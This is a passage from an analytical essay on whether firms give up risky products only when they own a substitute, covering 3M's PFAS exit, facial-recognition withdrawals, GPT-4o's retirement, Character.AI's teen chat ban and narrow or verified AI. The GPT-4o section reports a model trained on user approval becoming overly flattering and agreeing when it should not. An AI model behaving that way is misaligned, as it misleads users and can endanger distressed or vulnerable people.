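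By then 3M faced large lawsuits over PFAS, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $10.3 billion to American water suppliers. In November 2026 it agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years to people who say PFAS made them ill, according to Reuters' *3M commits US$7.35 billion to settle ‘forever chemicals’-related claims* (2026). As many as 120,000 people could share the money, an average of about $61,000 each if all take part. *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'* (Boone, 2026) reports that 3M did not admit liability and can cancel the deal if too few people sign up.

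Together the two settlements equal more than 14 years of PFAS sales at the recent rate. But 3M owed compensation for past pollution whether or not it kept its factories open, and leaving PFOS in 2000 had not protected it from claims over PFOS it had already sold. Leaving PFAS could prevent only new claims. The existing claims probably still influenced the decision, because they showed how much new ones might cost. Possible European restrictions on PFAS gave 3M another reason to leave.

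3M's full exit is the clearest counterexample to the necessity claim, because the company gave up a business of this size without a replacement that would keep many of its customers. It had supplied about 90% of the coolant used in chip factories, according to an estimate quoted in Barron's. After the announcement, orders jumped at Solvay, the second-largest producer, and at Chinese companies, according to The Elec, a Korean trade publication. By 2025 Chinese firms were supplying Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Hsiao's *China fills PFAS-based coolant supply gap in South Korea's chip sector*. In The Engineer, another supplier advertised "exact chemical" replacements for 3M's discontinued fluids.

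Those competitors could expand because liability falls on each company separately. American courts made PFAS very expensive for 3M, which had made them for decades and had factories and assets the courts could reach. A Chinese company selling coolant to a Korean chipmaker has much less to fear from American lawsuits, so it could still profit from the sales 3M gave up. American rules made it hard for anyone to restart PFOS production after 3M left, but no worldwide rule kept other companies from selling the coolants.

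## AI products withdrawn with and without a replacement

When 3M stopped making PFAS coolants, its competitors took the orders. AI companies that withdraw a product have the same problem, and they can bring it back more easily than a chemical company can rebuild a plant. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited sales of facial recognition and offered police nothing in its place. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a chatbot model that some users had grown attached to, and moved them to its own newer models. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, stopped under-18s from chatting freely and gave them interactive stories instead.

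### Facial recognition for police

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of measurements and looks for the closest match in a database. Police use it to identify people caught on camera. Researchers had found the software less accurate for people with darker skin, and a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, protests drew attention to how police use technology, and three large companies changed their facial recognition policies within four days of each other.

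IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June 2020 that the company was leaving the general-purpose facial recognition business (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). IBM also said it would stop developing and researching the technology (Peters, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, 2020). Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition software two days later, and Microsoft followed the next day with a promise that differed in scope from the other two.

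| Company | What it stopped | What it left open | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering, developing or researching general-purpose facial recognition | Systems built for a particular purpose | No end date |
| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition's facial recognition | Use by groups that help trafficking victims and missing children | One year, later extended indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Sales to police departments in the United States | Sales to other customers | Until a federal law governs the technology |

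Krishna asked only for a national dialogue in his letter and did not make a legal framework a condition. One trade newsletter, Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020), nevertheless described IBM as waiting for such a framework too.

None of the three companies had much to lose. CNBC reported in 2020, citing a person familiar with the decision, that facial recognition did not bring IBM significant revenue. Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches, according to the Washington Post in 2019. Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to American police departments. When a product earns so little, even a modest risk to a firm's reputation can justify withdrawing it, with or without a substitute. These withdrawals are therefore only weak evidence against the claim that restraint requires a substitute,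 much like Monsanto's willingness to abandon PCB coatings.

Amazon and Microsoft both wanted a federal law, but for a different reason from DuPont's. DuPont asked governments for a rule that would make its exit permanent and bind its competitors, whereas the kind of law Microsoft described would have let Microsoft start selling. Amazon likewise hoped its one-year pause would give Congress "enough time to implement appropriate rules", according to Security Sales & Integration's *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year* (2020).

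Congress passed no such law that year. In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause without giving a reason (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software*, 2021). The ACLU (2021), a civil liberties group that had campaigned against police use of facial recognition, described the extension as indefinite and said the threats were "identical today" to those of a year earlier.

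Later government projects raised questions about what the companies' promises covered. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that would include matching faces for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was not general-purpose facial recognition. In 2024 FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, found that the FBI had begun a project using Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon said its pause applied only to police use of the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that nothing suggested the FBI was using that feature. Microsoft added a restriction that year, barring American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

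IBM's contract is hard to reconcile with the intent of its 2020 letter, though the letter's phrase "general purpose" may allow it. Amazon's explanation is more convincing because Rekognition also identifies objects such as weapons. The companies could narrow or end their policies without anyone else's approval, so it is unclear whether all three still stand in late 2026.

The withdrawals did little to reduce police use of facial recognition, because most police forces were buying it from other companies. The New York Times reported in June 2020 that Detroit police had arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match. The software came from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, and used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing.

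Clearview AI, a start-up, had copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites. In January 2020, five months before IBM's letter, it said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the past year. Clearview did not need the large companies to leave to find customers, so their exit probably explains little of its growth, but it did not hinder Clearview either. Selling to police was most of Clearview's business, so even severe embarrassment was unlikely to make it stop.

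The ACLU sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting measurements of their faces. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. Police in other states could still buy it. By the test used for the chemicals, the large companies mostly refrained from selling facial recognition to American police, but specialist companies continued to sell it to them.

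### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the standard model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made it so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions in training. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree when it should not.

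A companion that always agrees can be dangerous for a lonely or distressed user. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o, and other families sued in November. The DeepLearning.AI article *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or roughly 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, show signs of suicidal intent, excessive emotional attachment to the chatbot, or both. The estimate covers every model in ChatGPT, so it doesn't separate out GPT-4o's share. It also doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the distress or distressed people sought it out.

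OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI owned the substitute, which was more capable in most respects and less sycophantic. Customers did not have to install anything or pay more, so GPT-5 was what the refrigeration industry would call a drop-in substitute. Yet so many users protested that OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days.

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work, and had preferred the model's conversational style. For them, that style was part of the product, and a better score on a coding test did not make up for losing it. OpenAI could also easily reverse the earlier withdrawal, because it still had the model and only had to put it back in a menu.

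OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time did not bring it back. The company had given its newer models more personality controls and made them better at generating creative ideas. It said it was retiring GPT-4o "because these improvements are now in place" and because most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026).

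Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* converts that to about 800,000 people, but it seems to apply a daily percentage to ChatGPT's weekly users, so the real number was probably lower. But 0.1% understates the model's appeal to those who could still choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. That is still a small group, though some of them cared a great deal about the model.

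OpenAI cited usage, not safety, as its reason for retiring GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The article also reported that the company handled GPT-4o more carefully than the other models because people had grown attached to its "people-pleasing communication style". OpenAI may have had safety in mind without saying so. Unlike Purdue with its old OxyContin tablet, it had nothing to gain by calling the model unsafe, and it was defending lawsuits from people who said GPT-4o was dangerous.

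If OpenAI retired the product only because few people used it, the retirement was routine and does not count as restraint. Either way, OpenAI waited until few customers would object, so the retirement is a poor example of a firm giving up something valuable for safety.

The withdrawal also left out the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI told users in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the models would remain available there. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already started building their own versions of GPT-4o in the days before the withdrawal. They were probably a small minority, since most people had already moved to OpenAI's newer models, but those most determined to keep GPT-4o may also have been the most dependent on it.

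OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded partly because the newer models had become more like it. Making a replacement more like the original helps a firm keep its customers, but it may also bring back some of the risk. A CFC substitute could cool a refrigerator just as well without chlorine, which customers had no reason to want. With GPT-4o, the warmth that customers wanted was close to the flattery that worried critics. A model can be warm without agreeing with everything a user believes, but a company that judges its success by user satisfaction could easily overlook the difference.

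### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI took the opposite approach, offering a replacement deliberately unlike the original. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021. Its users create characters and talk to them for as long as they like. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide as a result of long and intimate conversations with its characters. The case ended in a settlement, but other families sued too.

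On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce a new age-checking system (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It first limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the limit to zero. The company had previously tried parental controls and stricter filters. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That question concerns the long, private conversations that Character.AI sold, not just whether a character might produce something obscene or encourage self-harm.

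About 10% of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. By that count, the company was giving up open-ended chat with about two million people, which was more, relative to its size, than any of the facial recognition companies gave up. The true number may have been higher, because the company relied heavily on the ages users declared. Teenagers who passed as adults would keep the original product. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban but that others questioned how the age checks would work.

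The replacement, Stories, lets teenagers choose characters and a genre and make choices as the plot unfolds. They also kept access to other features, such as games and a video feed. The company described Stories as "a guided way to create and explore fiction, in lieu of open-ended chat", according to the TechCrunch article *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*. Some safety advocates were unconvinced, and YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) interprets the launch as an attempt to bring the same users back.

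Stories could replace chat for users who wanted to invent an adventure, but it was a poor substitute for those who wanted a character to ask about their day and remember the answer. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reports that teenagers wrote on Reddit about their grief when chat ended, and that one had "cried over it for days". Such posts support the company's worry about attachment, but they also show how little Stories offered the most attached users. The ban affected healthier uses too. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers who had studied young users argue that it ended creative and playful experiments.

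Rivals began recruiting these teenagers almost immediately. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) interviewed four developers of small companion apps. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said people were leaving Character.AI and "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it". He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Minh Luong found the first 10,000 users of his platform, OpenCharacter, by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and the platform later reached 100,000 users.

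These apps may be worse for the teenagers who use them. OpenCharacter let people connect AI models that had their safety limits removed. Luong, who could read users' conversations, said that most were romantic or sexual and that his users seemed fairly young, though he collected no data on their age. Many of the sites the Bureau examined only asked users to tick a box to prove their age.

But even 100,000 users of all ages is only a twentieth of the roughly two million under-18s whom Character.AI had cut off. The Bureau's reporting shows that some teenagers moved to less careful apps, but not that most did. Others may have gone to larger companion apps or general chatbots, lied about their age, or stopped. In August 2026 OpenAI, a much larger company, launched ChatGPT for Teens, which offered teenagers open-ended conversation. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026)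 reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that most of the product's safeguards failed and recommended that nobody under 18 use it.

### Whether the restriction bankrupted Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it ended chat for minors. Its revenue rose after the restriction, so the figures do not support the conclusion that restraint ruined the company. At the end of 2025 it was reportedly heading for annual revenue of $50 million, or about $4.2 million a month. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million. About $2.8 million of this came from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, according to a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, cited in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). Advertising had brought in $0.5 million in July 2025, its first full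 month.

The problem was the cost of running the characters. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from the same declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Even after those cuts, computing alone cost more per month than the app's revenue in its best month. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

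If minors had brought in a tenth of revenue, in line with their share of users, having them back in August 2026 would have added about $0.6 million, before the cost of running their chats. The company would still have been losing more than $7 million a month.

The app's audience may have shrunk by more than the restriction can explain. The declaration lists about 12 million monthly users, compared with the 20 million reported in October 2025. The two figures may not be comparable, but if they are, the app lost about eight million users, of whom about two million could have been minors. The declaration also does not show whether the company counted the 12 million before or after it ended chat for minors.

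Legal trouble contributed to the bankruptcy. In its filings, the company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). According to Rijo, the lawsuits and regulators also put off investors, a serious problem for a company that depends on new investment to cover its losses. The restriction could reduce the risk of new claims but could not undo the old ones, much as 3M still owed compensation for PFOS it had sold before 2000.

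The bankruptcy also means somebody else will decide whether the restriction lasts. On 2 December, Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company backed by an investment fund, as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer worth over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The court has set a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million, which would cover about three months of losses at the app's recent rate.

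Under the sale terms, Character.AI will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer, and it says the buyer is committed to keeping its safety standards. Withholding the data protects conversations that minors have already had, if the company knows which users are minors, but does not by itself prevent the new owner from letting teenagers open new accounts and chat again. A buyer with losses on this scale will need either much cheaper computing or more paying users, and Stories gives it little reason to keep teenagers out of chat unless the product becomes profitable.

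By the time of the auction, the restriction had held for about a year under an owner facing lawsuits and investigations. In October, dozens of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with unresolved safety issues as well as privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If the court or the states make the restriction a condition of the sale, the new owner will have to keep it even if serving teenagers would be profitable. Otherwise, whether it lasts will depend mainly on how much the new owner fears being sued.

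## Narrow and verified AI as substitutes for general-purpose models

Character.AI replaced one feature for one group of users. Some researchers want a much larger substitution, with the world relying on safer kinds of AI instead of building ever more capable general-purpose models. A general-purpose model is sold for a wide range of tasks, including acting as an agent. A narrow system works in one domain and can do little outside it. A verified system's behaviour or output is checked against a formal specification, by proof or an equivalent method.

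If narrow or verified systems could do the same work, a developer that owned them might be able to give up its general-purpose models and still prosper.

### The CFC comparison in proposals for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international body should have the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and cloud companies would enforce the limit. Narrow systems for jobs such as medical imaging and fraud detection would stay legal. They cited the move from CFCs to HFCs and the end of leaded petrol as precedents, and noted that unleaded petrol was less competitive at first but caught up after governments restricted leaded petrol.

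In both precedents, the rule did much to create the market for the replacement, which supports the order of events in the proposal. The precedents are less helpful on whether customers would accept the replacement. A refrigerator running on HFC-134a keeps food as cold as one running on CFCs, but a fraud detector cannot draft a contract as a general-purpose model can. Hausenloy and colleagues call the disadvantage of safer designs a "safety tax" and concede that none of the safer designs they mention can compete with an opaque model that has more computing power. They therefore want a ban, but do not address whether governments would agree to one.

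Under MAGIC, too, no company would own the substitute. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, and member states would share the results at little or no cost. This may be fairer than letting one firm profit, but no company would have the commercial reason to defend the ban that DuPont had to defend the ozone treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues also warn that researchers might learn to get the same ability out of a smaller opaque model, and if that method leaked, others could use it to make the largest models more capable. This problem has no parallel in refrigerants, since nothing DuPont learned about HFC-134a made CFCs more destructive.

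*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) makes a more general version of the argument. It starts from clean energy, where governments have reduced the harm from fossil fuels partly by advancing technologies that replace them. It proposes doing the same for other risks by changing the order in which technologies arrive, which can be done by delaying a dangerous one, speeding up a safer one, or both. Timing mattered for refrigerants too, because each HCFC machine sold strengthened the case for phasing HCFCs out later. Businesses are now rebuilding their work around general-purpose models, so a narrow substitute that arrives in five years will probably face more resistance than it would today.

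The version closest to the necessity claim is about states. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers had limited work on an important weapon without already having a substitute for it.

They explain away the apparent exceptions. The major powers that signed the Biological Weapons Convention already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought germ warfare would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting nuclear weapons in space when few people thought they would be militarily useful there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United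 States withdrew once they began to look viable.

This warning is useful, but it supports the case for safer substitutes less than it seems to. States gave up biological weapons because the hydrogen bomb served the same purpose better, and nobody presented it as safer. If the pattern holds for AI, a narrow system would have to match what a general-purpose model does for a country's power, and its safety would matter little. Major powers have also had few occasions to set such a precedent, so the lack of one is weak evidence that it cannot happen. Smaller countries have given up nuclear weapons without any technical substitute, relying instead on protection from larger ones. Such guarantees, like the payments that Oye and Maxwell proposed, can sometimes make restraint possible without a substitute.

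Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect self-restraint by companies and professional bodies to fail when a technology would make its first inventor extremely rich.

### Protein models, humanist superintelligence, Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI

The most successful narrow systems work on proteins and cannot do general tasks such as writing an email or operating a computer. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into from its amino acid sequence. It learned to do this from known structures and from comparing related proteins across species. Other models work in the opposite direction, starting with a shape and finding a sequence that would fold into it. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, refines a random cloud of points step by step into the backbone of a new protein that should fit a chosen target. A separate model then proposes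 amino acids that would fold into that backbone, and a structure predictor checks the result.

Narrow AI systems are also good business, on a modest scale. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Alphabet, signed its first two large partnerships in January 2024, with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drugmakers together paid $82.5 million up front and promised up to about $2.9 billion more if the drugs met agreed milestones.

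A narrow system can still be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted would be far deadlier. Such a system will not pursue goals of its own, but people can misuse it, so replacing a general-purpose model with narrow ones could become a regrettable substitution.

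Microsoft's programme is broader. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI division, promised very capable systems that would stay within limits and mostly address particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He contrasted them with unbounded, highly autonomous AI. But his plans also included an AI companion for everyone, which is hard to call narrow.

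Microsoft's main example in medicine, the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, blurs the boundary between narrow and general AI because it is a narrow product built on a general-purpose model. It asks questions about a case, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis. In 2025 Microsoft reported that the system solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20% for a group of doctors working without reference books or colleagues. It did so by having the model play several doctors who check one another, and its best result used OpenAI's o3.

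LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, aims to build AI that is not an agent at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes the design, which they call "Scientist AI". One part proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the other weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system has no goals and takes no actions. It might answer that a drug has a 7% chance of damaging the liver, but it would not order the drug, run the trial or try to make its prediction come true.

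The design's weakness as a substitute is that customers increasingly pay for AI that carries out tasks. They could ask a Scientist AI which step would most probably achieve an aim, carry out the step and ask again, but that would rebuild the agent that Bengio wants to avoid. A more immediate use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high. LawZero would then be selling a safety device for other companies' general-purpose agents, and would gain customers as the number of agents grew.

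"Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of designs that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

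In an insulin pump controller, for example, the world model is a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change the patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that blood sugar never fall below 4 millimoles per litre. The AI can use any method to choose a dose, but the pump delivers it only if the verifier can prove that blood sugar will not fall below this limit for any meal or level of exercise that the equations allow. Otherwise, the pump uses a simpler, more cautious rule.

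The guarantee applies only to what the equations include, so a dose proven safe can still be dangerous if the patient has an infection that the model leaves out. Doctors can measure such errors for a pump and allow for them, but nobody knows how to write an adequate model of the people involved when an agent negotiates, writes software and advises strangers, or how to formally define harm to them. Supporters reply that AI may soon help write both the model and the definition, and that even a cautious world model would be better than none.

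| Candidate | Owner | Source of money | What a general-purpose model's customer would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and drug-design models | Alphabet, universities, drug companies | Research partnerships and grants | Everything outside biology |
| Humanist superintelligence | Microsoft | Microsoft's software and cloud sales | Depends on the limits Microsoft sets for each product |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Donations | The ability to hand over a task |
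| Guaranteed safe AI | No single owner | Grants, including a £59 million British government programme | Any task without a formal specification |

None of these is a drop-in substitute for a general-purpose model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the easiest replacement to adopt was another general-purpose model. Narrow systems can be the better choice for customers that do one task millions of times, such as screening card payments, but many of those customers already use them.

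Ownership is also a problem. Alphabet sells Gemini, its general-purpose model, and by 2026 Microsoft was offering Anthropic's Claude on its cloud platform. Both companies could profit from the substitute without giving up general-purpose models, just as Philip Morris International could profit from a substitute while still selling cigarettes. LawZero has no competing product to protect, but it lacks profits to spend on defending a rule.

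### What customers buy in a general-purpose model

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how much freelance work AI agents could do. They gave agents real paid projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that the model scored 41.3%, while the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

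A business that commissions this sort of work does not know what it will need next month. With a general-purpose model, it can buy one subscription and try it on whatever comes up. With narrow systems, it would have to find a good one for each field, learn to use it and connect it to the others, and many projects would fit none of them. The index probably explains why customers value breadth, although it does not measure spending and even the best model failed on nearly three projects in five.

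It also shows that general-purpose models are improving very quickly. In October 2025 a good narrow tool could look attractive compared with an agent that failed 97.5% of the time. DuPont's chemists knew what they had to match because CFCs did not improve while the company looked for a replacement, but anyone developing a narrow substitute for Claude has to match a product whose score has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

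Customers pay extra for capability, too. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research firm's profile of the company, lists Fable 5.1, the model before Fable 5.2, at two and a half times the price of Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text. It also says that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the summer of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. If customers react within months to differences between general-purpose models, a developer that sold only narrow models could expect to lose many customers quickly.

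Developers earn money from products aimed at one profession, but these are usually general-purpose models with added instructions, data and connections to other software. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Spellbook's software and Claude for Legal are both narrow products, but they depend on general-purpose models. Revenue from such products therefore gives a developer another reason to improve the underlying model and no reason to hold it back.

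General-purpose models are now entering the field where narrow systems have done best. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised models helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

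That help makes the result less of a defeat for narrow systems, because GPT-6.2 needed them. But it also makes them complements to GPT-6.2, products used together with it, rather than substitutes. The owner of a complement usually gains when the other product sells well. DuPont could hope to sell more HFC-134a once CFCs were gone, whereas the owner of a protein model that GPT-6.2 uses as a tool may sell less if GPT-6.2 is withdrawn, and so has little reason to support a ban.

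Scientific work also brings in little money so far. According to Sacra, Anthropic does not separately report any commercially significant revenue from science. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of biological datasets by about 950 Claude agents. The search ran for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. The agents used 210 million tokens, the units of text by which developers charge. Even if every token were charged at $50 per million, the price of text written by Fable 5.1, the whole search would have cost a customer $10,500.

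### Verification attached to a general-purpose model

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean's community certified it the next day.

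This is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. The statement of the theorem is the specification, and Lean is the verifier. The statement is short enough for mathematicians to confirm that it means what it should. Mathematics doesn't need the third and hardest component, a model of the physical world. People can know that the theorem is true without trusting Claude or understanding how it found the argument.

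However, Lean verified only the proof, not Claude itself. Claude can also write software, operate a computer or help someone plan a crime, and the certificate gives no assurance about its behavior in those tasks. Verification made Claude's output more valuable, since a 17-million-line proof that nobody could check would have been worth very little. Lean is free, so most of any money made from verified mathematics goes to whoever sells the model. In this case, a developer can sell verification alongside a general-purpose model, and verification increases demand for such a model.

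A developer could turn this into a real restriction by releasing a general-purpose model's output only when it passed a formal check. Customers could then buy proofs, and perhaps software that provably met its specification, but not animations, marketing plans or conversations, because nobody can formally specify what makes those good. Such a product would be much safer, but it would serve only part of the market.

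Anthropic has also published FlashProve, which uses cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a given output without revealing the model itself. That could help inspectors enforce a treaty, because a company could not secretly swap in a different model. FlashProve does not prove that the output is correct or harmless. According to Sacra, Anthropic describes FlashProve as intermediate research and has no plans to deploy it.

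### How much narrow revenue a developer would need

The detailed accounts Anthropic published before going public in November 2026 can be used to estimate what giving up general-purpose models would cost it. Usage charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%, and both came mainly from Claude.

A substitute for Claude may have profit to replace, even though Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that only one of the company's last seven quarters was profitable. But the third-quarter loss had unusual causes. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) quotes the company attributing it mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges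 for matching donations. Computing on long contracts costs much less. Giving up Claude would also cut revenue immediately, while many of the expenses would continue.

A better measure of the loss is the revenue that would disappear minus the costs that would disappear with it. If G is a year's revenue from general-purpose models, A is the cost the company would avoid by dropping them, and m is the share of narrow revenue left after paying for the computing behind it, then the narrow revenue needed to break even is:

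N = (G − A) / m

Four times the third-quarter revenue gives a G of $67.8 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the quarter, or $39.5 billion over a year. If Anthropic could avoid all of that cost, it would have to replace $28.4 billion, or 42% of G. The narrow business would need sales of $35 billion a year if it kept 80% of its revenue after computing costs, as many software companies do, and the full $67.8 billion if it kept only 42%.

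Anthropic probably could not avoid all of its computing costs, because it has signed contracts for about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its customers have made no similar commitments, and Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this mismatch would squeeze the company's margins if demand slowed. The table therefore includes a case in which Anthropic can avoid only half of its current computing costs.

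| Share of narrow revenue left after computing | Narrow revenue needed if all computing costs are avoidable | If half are avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 42%, as for Anthropic now | $68 billion | $115 billion |
| 60% | $47 billion | $80 billion |
| 80% | $35 billion | $60 billion |

These figures may be too high because they assume that spending on staff, research and marketing would stay the same, and a narrow company would probably need less of all three. A lower estimate starts from Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which subtracts those costs but not share-based pay or the donation charges. That profit was 15% of third-quarter revenue, or $10.2 billion annualized. A narrow business that kept 30% of its revenue on the same basis would need $34 billion in annual revenue to match that profit, and one that kept 50% would need $20 billion. Sacra cautions that the computing figure includes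 more than the cost of serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate a true gross margin.

Even $20 billion is far more than narrow AI has been shown to earn for a developer. The up-front payments in Isomorphic's first two partnerships came to less than half a day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Drug royalties could eventually be much larger, and they are almost all profit. But with a 10% royalty, a developer would need drugs with $284 billion in annual sales to replace $28.4 billion. Keytruda, a cancer treatment and the best-selling medicine of 2024, sold about $29.5 billion that year, so the developer would need nine or ten drugs that size.

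The break-even figure also keeps rising. On the 80% assumption, it would have been about $30 billion based on second-quarter results, and it rose by more than $5 billion in three months. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue had reached a yearly rate of $80 billion by the end of October, which would put the break-even figure near $42 billion if margins held.

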